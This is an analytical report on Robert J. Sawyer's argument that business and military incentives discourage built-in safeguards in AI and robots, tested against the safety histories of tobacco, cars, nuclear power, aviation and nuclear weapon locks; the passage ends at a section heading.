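# Commercial and military incentives against building fundamental safeguards into AI and robotics

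## The claim and what counts as a fundamental safeguard

AI systems and robots can hurt people, and the organisations that build and buy them largely decide how much protection to design in. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (1991), the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer argued that they will design in very little, because businesses dislike such protections and military funders want machines that can do harm. Whether he was right depends a good deal on whether a missing protection harms the maker and its customers or somebody else.

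Sawyer was answering a question about fiction. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics first appeared together in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or stand by while a human comes to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless obeying would break the First. The Third requires it to preserve itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov's fictional engineers build the Laws into the circuitry of the robot's brain. Clarke (1993) explained in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that, with this design, a robot should never even think of breaking them.

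### Sawyer's argument, step by step

Readers of Sawyer's novel *Golden Fleece* kept asking him about the Three Laws, believing they guided real AI research. He replied that they did not. He called them "cute suggestions" that had made for good puzzle stories, and said that no computer or robot then in use had even the rudiments of them. He gave three reasons.

Sawyer's first point concerns timing. In Asimov's stories, engineers create an intelligent machine all at once, so they have an obvious moment to impose constraints on it. Real AI was arriving "by small degrees". Sawyer's example was ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. Nothing in its logic kept it from reopening a user's old mental wounds. Even if ELIZA was far too primitive to do real harm, someone would have to decide which later program was the first to need safeguards, and Sawyer asked,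 "Who would that someone be?"

This step does not depend on greed, and would apply equally to a field made up of charities. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a chapter on the governance of AI, makes a related point about machines in general. If engineers turn a simple mechanism into a progressively more intelligent robot, there is no specific threshold at which it becomes an agent, meaning something that people can usefully describe as pursuing goals. People can still draw an artificial line where there is no natural one, as legislatures do when they set a driving age without believing that everyone gains sound judgment at that age. Sawyer's first step does establish that somebody needs the authority to draw the line, and his second step is about why companies will not volunteer to draw it.

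AI is a business, he wrote, and businesses are "notoriously uninterested in fundamental safeguards", above all philosophic ones. His examples were the tobacco, car and nuclear industries. He claimed that none had said from the outset that fundamental safeguards were necessary, all had resisted safeguards that outsiders tried to impose, and none had accepted an absolute rule against ever harming people. He called these "quick examples" and offered no cases or dates, so the claims need checking against the industries' records. The three industries also hurt different people. A reactor accident threatens the neighbours, a car can kill its driver or a pedestrian, and cigarettes mostly kill the people who buy them. If tobacco companies resisted safeguards as well, the explanation cannot be only that the harm falls on outsiders. Part of it must be that customers fail to see the harm or cannot easily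 stop buying.

Third, Sawyer wrote that armed forces fund a huge amount of AI and robotics research to find ways of harming the people on "the other side". He concluded that there would never be a general law against harming human beings.

Military funding could block a general rule that covers every robot and still leave room for one that covers every robot outside the armed forces. British academics later wrote almost exactly that narrower rule, in a working group convened by UK research councils including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The group drew up five principles of robotics and, according to Bryson (2016) in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, intended the first three as corrections of Asimov's laws. The first says designers should not make robots whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, "except in the interests of national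 security". The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, attacked that exception on ethical and legal grounds. The British Standards Institution's guidelines on robot ethics, BS 8611, open with nearly the same rule, and the sentence that Digital Trends quoted from them contains no exception. Both documents guide designers and put nothing inside a machine. But the EPSRC wording fits Sawyer's prediction rather well, because a group trying to correct Asimov's laws put a military exemption in its first principle.

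Sawyer ended with a very broad idea of harm. It included the radiation that computer users were exposed to, which some then considered potentially dangerous, and unemployment, since a robot that obeyed the First Law could never take anybody's job. No useful machine will ever meet that standard, which is a reason to choose a less demanding one before looking at any evidence.

### The later versions

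Sawyer's later writing and a similar argument by the military analyst Peter W. Singer support only part of the claim, though people sometimes treat them as further support for all of it.

Sixteen years after the essay's first copyright date, Sawyer (2007) made the military argument again, but less firmly, in *Robot Ethics*, an editorial for the journal *Science*. He noted that South Korea had established a Robot Ethics Charter, that a European robotics network planned its own guidelines, and that Japan's trade ministry had issued policies for household robots. The United States had done nothing comparable, and he wrote that the number of American robots built for the military and designed to harm humans "may be the reason". The editorial omits the argument about business and instead doubts whether coded rules can govern complex robots, since a machine will follow the logic its programmers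 supply and the results may not be what they wanted. Sawyer also mentioned a Michigan jury that awarded $10 million to the family of the first person killed by a robot, in an accident in 1979. The award is at odds with his earlier pessimism, because such a verdict can make a company pay for a missing safeguard.

Singer (2009), then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, listed three problems with the Laws in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*. He wrote that they are a plot device and that nobody knows how to program them. The third problem, which he thought the most important, was that much of the funding for robotics came from the military, which he argued was paying for "the very opposite of Asimov's laws". It wanted robots that can kill, that refuse orders from unauthorised people, and that have no concern for their own survival. His example was the Reaper drone,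 which is armed with Hellfire missiles. He wrote nothing about commercial firms resisting safeguards.

In a longer essay published three months earlier, *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Singer (2009) reported that the American military had about 12,000 robots on the ground in Iraq by the end of 2008. The two models he described most fully, PackBot and Talon, went ahead of bomb-disposal teams to find and dismantle roadside explosives. So a good share of the military money was buying machines that kept people alive, though they were the buyer's own people. Singer also found military lawyers worried about robots that were both armed and autonomous, because with no human in the loop it is unclear who is accountable for a wrongful killing. He proposed letting robots use only non-lethal weapons autonomously and programming them so that only a human could authorise lethal force. He feared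 that policymakers and the technology were both pushing humans out of the loop, but a military whose lawyers raise the problem of accountability is not simply indifferent to safeguards.

Kai and Sawyer's *2025 Futurism with Sci‑Fi's Scion* (2025), a published conversation, returns to the commercial theme. Sawyer asked why anyone was building general AI "other than for the short-term buck", and pointed to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which had presented itself at its founding as altruistic and open. His criticism is about why companies build AI and barely covers which protections they leave out, so the early essay remains the source for the specific claim that businesses avoid fundamental safeguards.

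### What counts as a safeguard

Sawyer never defined "fundamental safeguard". Here it means a protection against harming people that the maker designs into a system and that the ordinary user cannot switch off. For example, a microwave oven stops heating when someone opens the door, and no button on the panel changes that. This standard is much lower than the First Law, since the oven has no concept of harm and can still start a fire, but an engineer can check whether a real machine meets it.

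A use restriction is a contractual or policy limit on what a customer may do with a system. A car-hire agreement may forbid driving on unpaved tracks, but the driver can still take the car down one. Use restrictions can deter some breaches because customers may fear losing the contract. However, they depend on the customer's honesty or on someone noticing a breach, and a company can drop them by rewriting a document.

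External harm, which economists call an externality, falls on people who neither make nor buy a product, so the product's price does not reflect it. For example, a motorcyclist who wakes a street at night pays nothing for the neighbours' lost sleep. Korinek and Balwit's examples of AI externalities include intrusive surveillance, unfair discrimination against loan applicants, and lower wages where machines displace workers. They do not conclude that society should eliminate every such effect. An AI system that creates great value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having, provided somebody has weighed the losses.

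These distinctions matter because "safety" can mean keeping a machine under its operator's control or protecting everyone else. Korinek and Balwit call the corresponding goals direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, and social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. They imagine a developer who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system works as its operator intends, while other people bear the effects. They write that the developer's main aim is direct alignment and that social alignment "may be an afterthought".

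Asimov's Laws contain both kinds of protection. The Second Law requires obedience, which customers will pay for. The First Law protects strangers, and Asimov ranked it higher, so a robot must refuse any order from its owner that would hurt someone. Many buyers would prefer the reverse ranking. Singer's military customer is the clearest case. It wants a robot that ignores the enemy's orders, which is a demanding control safeguard, but that kills when its own side orders it to.

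So a company can spend heavily on safety without contradicting Sawyer's argument, if the money goes toward making the product do what its buyer tells it to. Many protections serve both groups. A car that brakes for pedestrians also protects its owner from a lawsuit and damage to the car. The hard test is a safeguard that has a downside for the buyer and mainly benefits people outside the sale.

### Five parts that evidence can test

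With those terms fixed, Sawyer's claim separates into five statements.

1. Makers do not call for fundamental safeguards at the outset. Sawyer wrote that "not one" of his three industries had done so, and a single clear case of early advocacy would refute him on that, though the general tendency might survive.
2. Makers resist externally imposed safeguards, which are protections that a law, regulator or court requires. Lobbying records and court filings are the natural evidence.
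3. Makers accept no absolute ban on harming people.
4. Military funders do not want such safeguards. Here one has to separate wanting a weapon that kills enemy soldiers, which is hardly in dispute, from wanting no protection for civilians or for the weapon's own crew.
5. Today's systems lack fundamental safeguards. This is the only statement about the machines themselves, and inspecting or testing them can settle it.

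The third statement is probably true but proves the least. Clarke showed that robots in Asimov's own stories often cannot act at all without some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk is tolerable. In the first story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. The Law's terms are also hard to define. Robots in the stories have to work out whether hurt feelings count as harm, and a designer who defines "human" narrowly can leave most people unprotected without changing the Law. No hospital could accept an absolute ban on causing harm either, so we can infer very little about a company's motives from its refusal to adopt one.

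### From incentive to outcome

Sawyer moved quickly from the first four statements, which are about what people want, to the fifth, which is about what they build. But a safeguard may get built despite an incentive against it, because other forces also affect the decision. A legislature can require the safeguard or tax the harm, and injured people can sue. Korinek and Balwit add informal pressures from employees and shareholders who object to conduct they think unethical, customers who take their money elsewhere, and developers whose own norms limit what they are willing to make. They consider these norms insufficient without law, partly because such norms affect a corporation only through the people who work for it.

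There may also be a commercial incentive to build safeguards. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) urged their colleagues to work out how a software agent could avoid doing harm, partly because "society will reject autonomous agents" unless there is some credible means of making them safe. If they were right, a maker that skimps on safeguards loses its market. This was a prediction, and the incentive works best where buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Where they cannot, a maker can benefit from just looking safe, which may cost less. The incentive also does little for people other than the buyer and seller unless their objections reach the buyer. But the paper does show that researchers were calling for built-in protection in 1994, the later of Sawyer's two copyright dates, when Sawyer was explaining why industry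 would not provide it.

The inference also fails in the other direction, since a safeguard can be missing because nobody knows how to make it. Rodney Brooks of iRobot, the company behind both PackBot and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Singer why its robots did not follow Asimov: "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." Sawyer has also offered two technical explanations, neither of which involves profit or war. In *Robot J. Sawyer* (1998), a broadcast sketch from 2020 Vision, he played an android who mocks the "Laws of Robotics" fallacy, arguing that complex systems produce behaviour nobody planned. In the keynote address *AI and Sci-Fi*, Sawyer (2012) went further and suggested that the first true AI might emerge unplanned from systems built for other purposes, in which case no designer would have had the chance to install safeguards.

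The absence of a safeguard is therefore weak evidence for Sawyer's claim on its own, as is an incentive to leave one out. To distinguish unwillingness from inability, we need cases in which a maker had a workable safeguard, knew roughly what it would cost, and left it out, or in which the maker added the safeguard only after a law or verdict made it pay for the harm.

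## How the tobacco, car and nuclear power industries treated safeguards

Courts, regulators and accident inquiries have examined all three of Sawyer's industries in detail, so their records are a good place to look for makers that left out a workable safeguard they had available. The records can also be used to check his claims that makers never asked for safeguards at the outset, resisted the ones outsiders imposed, and accepted no absolute ban on harming people. The evidence for these claims is strongest for tobacco and weakest for nuclear power.

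### Tobacco

On 4 January 1954, American cigarette makers published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. Experiments on mice had just drawn wide attention to the theory that smoking causes cancer. According to *TIRC Announced*, an archived note that draws on later court papers, 14 companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement and aimed it at an estimated 43 million people. The sponsors wrote that even the suspicion of serious disease was "a matter of deep concern to us". They promised to pay for research on tobacco and health, and created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to manage it.

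Before what looked like a fairly early call for safety research, the cigarette companies had made a less public agreement not to compete on safety. According to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a U.S. Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, the presidents of five companies met in 1953 to plan a joint response to the health scare. They agreed that no manufacturer would "seek a competitive advantage" by implying that its cigarettes were less risky than the others. Normally, when one firm sells a safer product, its rivals have to copy it, and the companies agreed not to start that process.

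At least one tobacco industry insider saw the large commercial reward for safety that the companies were giving up. The Washington Post Magazine (1999) printed a mid-1950s memo from Hill & Knowlton, the industry's public relations firm, which quoted an unnamed company research director. He thought it would be wonderful to be first with a "cancer-free cigarette" and imagined the effect on the competition.

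It is hard to say whether anyone could have built a safer cigarette. William Farone, who did much of Philip Morris's research on safer cigarettes before leaving in 1984, told The Washington Post Magazine that the knowledge to make cigarettes considerably safer already existed. The companies worked on safer designs from the 1950s, but the effort faded in the 1980s, partly because designs failed and partly because company lawyers feared that a safer brand would create liability for all the others. Critics of American liability law think carmakers face the same problem, since a better design can look like proof that the old one was defective. *Search for the Safe Cigarette* (2005), a law article on that theory, concedes that direct evidence of such effects "remains elusive".

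The federal government made that accusation in court as part of a racketeering suit it filed in 1999. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the government had failed to prove the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. This is the finding closest to Sawyer's charge about safeguards.

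In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) found that the tobacco companies had committed fraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. Scientists did not reach a consensus that smoking causes disease until the Surgeon General's report of 1964, but the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence before then, and from the 1950s they ran a joint campaign to deny it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of the groups that joined the suit, quotes Kessler's finding that the companies had known many of the facts for at least 50 years. She also found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records a $2.75 million sanction against Philip Morris after eleven of its executives violated an order in the case to preserve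 evidence.

The judgment cost the companies little. Kessler had dismissed the government's claim for past medical spending early on, and in 2005 an appeals court blocked its claim for $280 billion in profits. The government then asked for a $130 billion programme to help smokers quit, but political appointees cut the demand to $14.5 billion. Kessler concluded that she could not order even that, because the racketeering law allowed her only to prevent future fraud. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, stop using words such as "light" and "mild", and pay the government's legal costs. An appeals court upheld the companies' liability in 2009 and sent four narrower issues back to the lower court, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009). The corrective statements ran in 2017 and 2018, some 18 years after the government sued, according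 to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

State governments had done better in 1998, when the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, though the companies recovered much of it from smokers by raising prices. The industry was also less united against outside rules by then. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, and its competitors complained that the law would protect its market lead.

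Tobacco fits the charge of resistance well, but it is a weak model for most machines because a cigarette harms people when it works as designed. A carmaker can add a better brake and still have a car to sell, whereas a cigarette maker that wants to protect its customers has to remove the smoke that delivers their nicotine. That gives the maker an unusually strong reason to deny the harm altogether. Some AI products may share the problem, such as the polarising recommendation system that Korinek and Balwit imagined, which does damage by succeeding at holding people's attention. But a warehouse robot that crushes somebody's hand has malfunctioned, and its maker and buyer both want that fixed.

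### Cars

The American car industry is closer to the test case, because by 1955 Ford had a workable safeguard and a price for it. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, traces the idea to aviation, where crash researchers had shown that restraining people reduced their injuries. Ford's safety engineer, Alex Haynes, had spent eight years in aviation. His team compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar ones that did not, and found an improvement of about 60 percent for injuries of any degree. The sample was small, but studies at Cornell University also found that belts reduced injuries.

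Ford put the results into its 1956 models. Every car got stronger door latches, a steering wheel that collapsed slowly under the driver's chest, and a mirror with a plastic backing to hold the glass. These were fundamental safeguards in this report's sense because drivers could not switch them off. Seat belts and dashboard padding were optional. A belt cost Ford about $5, so fitting five to each of the 1.5 million cars it expected to sell would have cost $37.5 million, more than its advertising budget of about $21.8 million. Ford doubted that the public would use the belts.

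General Motors (GM), which had about half the market, opposed even this much. Its executives refused to help pay for the Cornell research, and its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that concluded it would be "unethical" to recommend belts until somebody proved they did no harm. The committee drew partly on a study in which researchers used window-washers' belts to strap drugged dogs into a falling cage. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the industry association never released it. The association also argued against a common standard for belts. Consumers Union then tested 39 brands and failed 26, including belts sold as options on GM's own Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

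#### Did safety fail to sell?

Ford promoted its safety package heavily from September 1955, then told its publicists in January 1956 to stop stressing safety. Chevrolet was outselling Ford, and the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," as The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements puts it (*1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, 1955).

The sales figures do not support the lesson that safety repels customers. Ford's car sales fell 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6 percent, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Customers ordered padding on 45 percent of 1956 Fords. Ford reported that one buyer in seven ordered belts, though Ronan also cites a count of 11 percent. By comparison, only 4 percent had ordered power steering in its first year. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress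 that the company suddenly needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month. These figures do not show what Ford would have sold with an ordinary campaign, however. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an enthusiasts' history, concludes that Ford neither gained nor lost sales and that most buyers ignored the campaign.

GM's opposition may have mattered as much as the sales. Ronan repeats the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's account that GM executives telephoned former colleagues at Ford to complain that the campaign made driving seem frightening. But the campaign had already led GM, which had said it would not offer belts, to start offering them by late 1955.

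Ronan estimated that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That death toll is surely too high, because it is based on Ford's figure of 20,000 lives saved a year and the assumption that everyone would have worn a belt. The carmaker Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. As late as the early 1980s, fewer than one in six American drivers wore a seat belt.

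#### Volvo, Nader and the airbag

In 1959 Volvo introduced Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt, which holds the chest as well as the hips. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent without charge. This suggests that the car industry had some interest in safeguards, although the reputation Volvo gained has also helped it sell many cars since.

American law changed after Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. That September Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars. The first standards took effect in 1968, about seventy years after Americans began buying cars.

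The hardest fight was over the airbag, which protects people without their having to do anything. Regulators proposed automatic protection in 1969. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, went to the White House to ask President Nixon for relief from the safety rules. GM sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then dropped the option for lack of demand. Drivers could be as hostile to safeguards as carmakers were. When 1974 models came with an interlock that kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts, public outcry led Congress to ban regulators from requiring it.

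In 1977 the US government ordered automatic protection in all new cars by the 1984 model year, and let carmakers choose between airbags and seat belts that fastened automatically. For nearly every model, they chose belts that owners could easily detach. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the rule, arguing that detachable belts would save few lives. Insurance companies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Justice White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against airbags. The Court held unanimously that regulators had acted arbitrarily because they had never considered simply requiring airbags.

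The plaintiff, State Farm, was an insurer that paid for injuries carmakers could ignore, so it had a financial reason to want a safeguard that the makers did not. By 1990 Chrysler, now under Iacocca, was fitting driver's airbags as standard and advertising them. Congress made front airbags compulsory in cars from the 1998 model year, nearly thirty years after the first proposal.

Whatever their motives for resisting airbags, carmakers were right about some of the dangers they warned of. Airbags killed about 290 people in low-speed American crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children and small adults. Early airbags inflated with great force, partly because the federal test required them to protect an unbelted adult man at 30 miles an hour. Later designs largely solved the problem.

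#### What the standards achieved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the vehicle safety standards, puts the number of deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019 at more than 860,000 in its announcement *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. The agency has an interest in a high estimate because it is assessing its own rules. The total also includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before any rule required it, so it does not measure the effect of regulation alone.

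Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, credited 37 percent of the benefits to equipment that makers fitted voluntarily and 63 percent to equipment that they fitted because of the standards. Their totals imply that each dollar spent on voluntary equipment returned about $14 in benefits, and each dollar spent on required equipment about $19. Those returns include a value for lost quality of life. They fall to about $3 and $4 when only economic costs are counted.

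Carmakers supplied more than a third of the benefit without being legally required to, though presumably some acted because they expected a rule. But until the government forced them to add them, they left out other protections that were at least as good value.

Buyers had more influence on car safety once they could compare crash ratings. The government began publishing ratings in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began its own tests in 1995. IIHS's *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* credits improvements made in response to those tests with saving 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The institute was evaluating its own programme, and it is difficult to separate the effect of ratings from that of other changes. Still, a rating gives a carmaker something to advertise that buyers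 can check. Ford now celebrates its 1950s crash tests and early dummies in its company history.

### Nuclear power

Of Sawyer's examples, nuclear power supports his argument least. American law allowed only the government to own reactors until 1954, and then let private companies own them only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. A Reactor Safeguards Committee, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, had been reviewing reactor designs since 1947. American companies therefore had to address safety before they could open a power reactor.

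In 1950 the committee proposed a simple rule for keeping the public at a distance. If P is a reactor's heat output in kilowatts, the radius of the empty zone around it, in miles, should be

R = 0.01 × √P

A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the rule would require about 17 miles of empty land in every direction. That would have kept nuclear plants far from most of their customers. General Electric's laboratory proposed instead to enclose a test reactor at West Milton, New York, in a steel sphere 225 feet across. Similar containment structures became normal for American power reactors. Engineers added them to other layers of protection, including metal tubes around the fuel, a thick steel vessel around the core, and control rods that shut the reactor down automatically.

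A company proposed containment, a fundamental safeguard, at the outset. Its reason was commercial, since containment made it possible to build reactors near cities, but it needed containment only because a government committee had made building without it so expensive.

The nuclear power industry was much less willing to bear the cost of an accident. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that the worst accident at a mid-sized reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Manufacturers told Congress they would not go ahead without protection from claims on that scale. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. The industry would not have to pay for any harm beyond the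 cap.

Since 1975 Congress has required every reactor owner to contribute after a serious accident at any reactor, and about $16 billion is now available. Liability is still capped, but each company has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

Companies also fought specific rules. When small-scale tests in the early 1970s raised doubts about emergency cooling systems, manufacturers and utilities argued against tighter requirements at long public hearings, while some of the government's own experts testified that the proposed rules were too weak. The companies resisted as Sawyer described, but the dispute was over how much protection to require in plants that already had several layers.

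#### Three Mile Island and after

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. The containment building, which the operators could not override, held nearly all of the dangerous material.

Before the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every American nuclear plant and grades it privately. Chief executives see how their plants compare with their rivals', and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The companies had understood that another accident at a badly run plant could force even well-run plants to close.

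Peer pressure among nuclear operators has limits as a safeguard. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. The owner had persuaded the regulator to let it run the plant past an inspection deadline, and later paid $28 million over false statements. The industry's own inspectors had also missed the damage.

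Japan's failure was larger. After the tsunami of March 2011 cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, three reactors melted down and about 150,000 people left their homes. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "manmade". It found that the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cause a total loss of power, but nobody had made TEPCO act. The commission blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government. It said the industry had lobbied to delay or soften new rules because they might interrupt operations or weaken its position in lawsuits. Cigarette makers' lawyers had similarly worried that safer brands would weaken the companies' position in court.

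Profit alone does not explain Fukushima, however. The Onagawa plant also belonged to a private utility and was closer to the earthquake, but it had been built nearly five metres higher above the sea than Fukushima Daiichi, and it shut down safely. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 belonged to the Soviet state, yet it lacked the kind of full containment building that American companies had been putting up since the 1950s.

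### What the comparison can support

The table sets the three industries against Sawyer's statements, with aviation added for contrast.

| Industry | Called for safeguards at the outset? | Resisted imposed safeguards? | Accepted an absolute ban on harm? | What brought safeguards in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | No. It promised research and denied the harm | Yes, for decades | No | Lawsuits and law, mostly limiting how companies sell cigarettes |
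| Cars | Not as an industry, though Nash, Ford and Volvo acted before the law | Yes, especially GM on belts and most makers on airbags | No | Federal standards, insurers, then buyers with crash ratings |
| Nuclear power | Partly. Licensing required them and General Electric proposed containment | Sometimes, over how much protection was enough | No | Licensing, then shared reputation and shared liability |
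| Aviation | Yes, in the 1920s | Sometimes | No | Law that the industry asked for, and passengers' fear of crashing |

None of the industries in the table accepted an absolute ban on harming people, but this part of Sawyer's claim proves the least. According to Smart Cities Dive, 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, even though the death rate per mile was the lowest since 2014. A carmaker that accepted such a ban would therefore have to stop selling cars. Volvo came nearest when it set the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in a new Volvo by 2020. It missed that goal, which was in any case much weaker than a ban.

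Sawyer's choice of examples is a more serious weakness. People remember tobacco, cars and nuclear power as safety stories because something went badly wrong in each, so a list chosen that way cannot show how often industries neglect safeguards. An opponent could just as quickly list cases where businesses embraced safeguards, beginning with Elisha Otis, who sold lifts in the 1850s by standing on a platform while an assistant cut the rope and his safety brake caught it. A defender of Sawyer could reply with asbestos and leaded petrol. To find out how often industries neglect safeguards, somebody would have to pick industries without knowing how they turned out.

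The aviation industry shows that businesses do not always resist safeguards. American aircraft makers and airlines lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which put pilots and aircraft under federal licensing, because they thought the public would not fly without it. The government had a strength standard for aircraft seat belts by 1950, but in 1955 the carmakers' association was still arguing that a standard for cars would be premature. Aviation companies had more reason to want safeguards because an air crash kills customers and crew together, destroys the aircraft and makes the front page, while car crashes kill people a few at a time and drivers tend to blame one another.

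Even aviation, which has good reasons to be careful, can cut a safeguard when a rival is ahead and customers would rather not pay for it. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing got the regulator's agreement to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining their pilots.

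In these industries, safeguards arrived when someone with power over the company stood to lose without them. Insurers paid for car injuries, so they sued over airbags and built crash laboratories. Nuclear operators could lose their whole business through another operator's mistake, so they inspected one another. Smokers had no comparable power over cigarette makers, because addiction made it hard to quit.

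Timing also affected how hard safeguards were to introduce. Reactors needed licences before the first private plant opened, when there were no existing owners to object and no factories to refit. Cars had been on sale for about seventy years before the first federal standards, and by then a safety rule meant changing millions of vehicles a year over the objections of some of the world's largest companies. If AI arrives gradually, as Sawyer expected, the car industry is the better comparison. It is also the industry where delay led to the most deaths that a known and fairly cheap device could have prevented.

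## How armed forces treated safeguards on their own weapons

Armed forces needed to make dangerous machines safe long before they had AI, so older weapons are a fair test of Sawyer's claim that military funders do not want safeguards. The test is whether armed forces will give up money or fighting power to stop a weapon from killing anyone but the enemy. The evidence is fullest for American nuclear weapons, because congressional investigators, historians and some of the engineers have published so much about them.

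### Always and never

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President orders it and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this basic requirement the "always/never rule".

Safety and reliability conflict in nuclear weapons because a device that can block an accidental explosion can also block a deliberate one. Crews kept the nuclear core of the first bombs apart from the explosives until shortly before use, which was very safe but slow. By the 1960s designers were sealing the core inside. *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*, in The National Interest, explains that this made weapons ready at once but raised the risk of accidents and unauthorised use.

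In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the nuclear laboratories, set limits on the chance of a nuclear explosion before anyone sends the arming signals. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. Those limits still apply. However, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by an expert panel for the House Armed Services Committee, also quotes a 1984 directive in which the Pentagon asked for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". That wording let the armed forces reject a safeguard by showing that it interfered with operations.

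### Coded locks

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, joined members of Congress on a tour of bases in Europe where allied aircraft carried American nuclear bombs. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) retold Agnew's story of asking a young American sentry what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without permission. The sentry was not sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

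Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, had already invented a better device, a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. He meant it to prevent accidents, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a former Sandia safety manager. Agnew saw that it could also control who used a weapon.

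The device became the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right number. The lock stops troops in the field from using the weapon on their own initiative if only a distant headquarters has the number, but if the officer guarding the weapon has it, preventing unauthorized use still depends on that officer.

In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered the locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims: stopping a lone "psychotic", meeting the legal requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and making a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought that no lock then available could fully achieve the last aim. He pointed out that commanders could always give the officer on the spot the number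 to open the lock, but acknowledged that this would return both readiness and control to what they had been before the locks.

Kennedy chose the widest of five options. It covered American as well as allied forces and cost about $23 million. He had stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to install locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

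The armed forces were less keen. Some official studies in 1961 concluded that guards were enough. Wilkes's device was originally called a "prescribed" action link, but the services insisted on "permissive", which suggests allowing use rather than restricting it. Stevens wrote that Sandia's engineers in Europe had to calm extreme resentment among the troops who received the locks.

#### The Minuteman zeros

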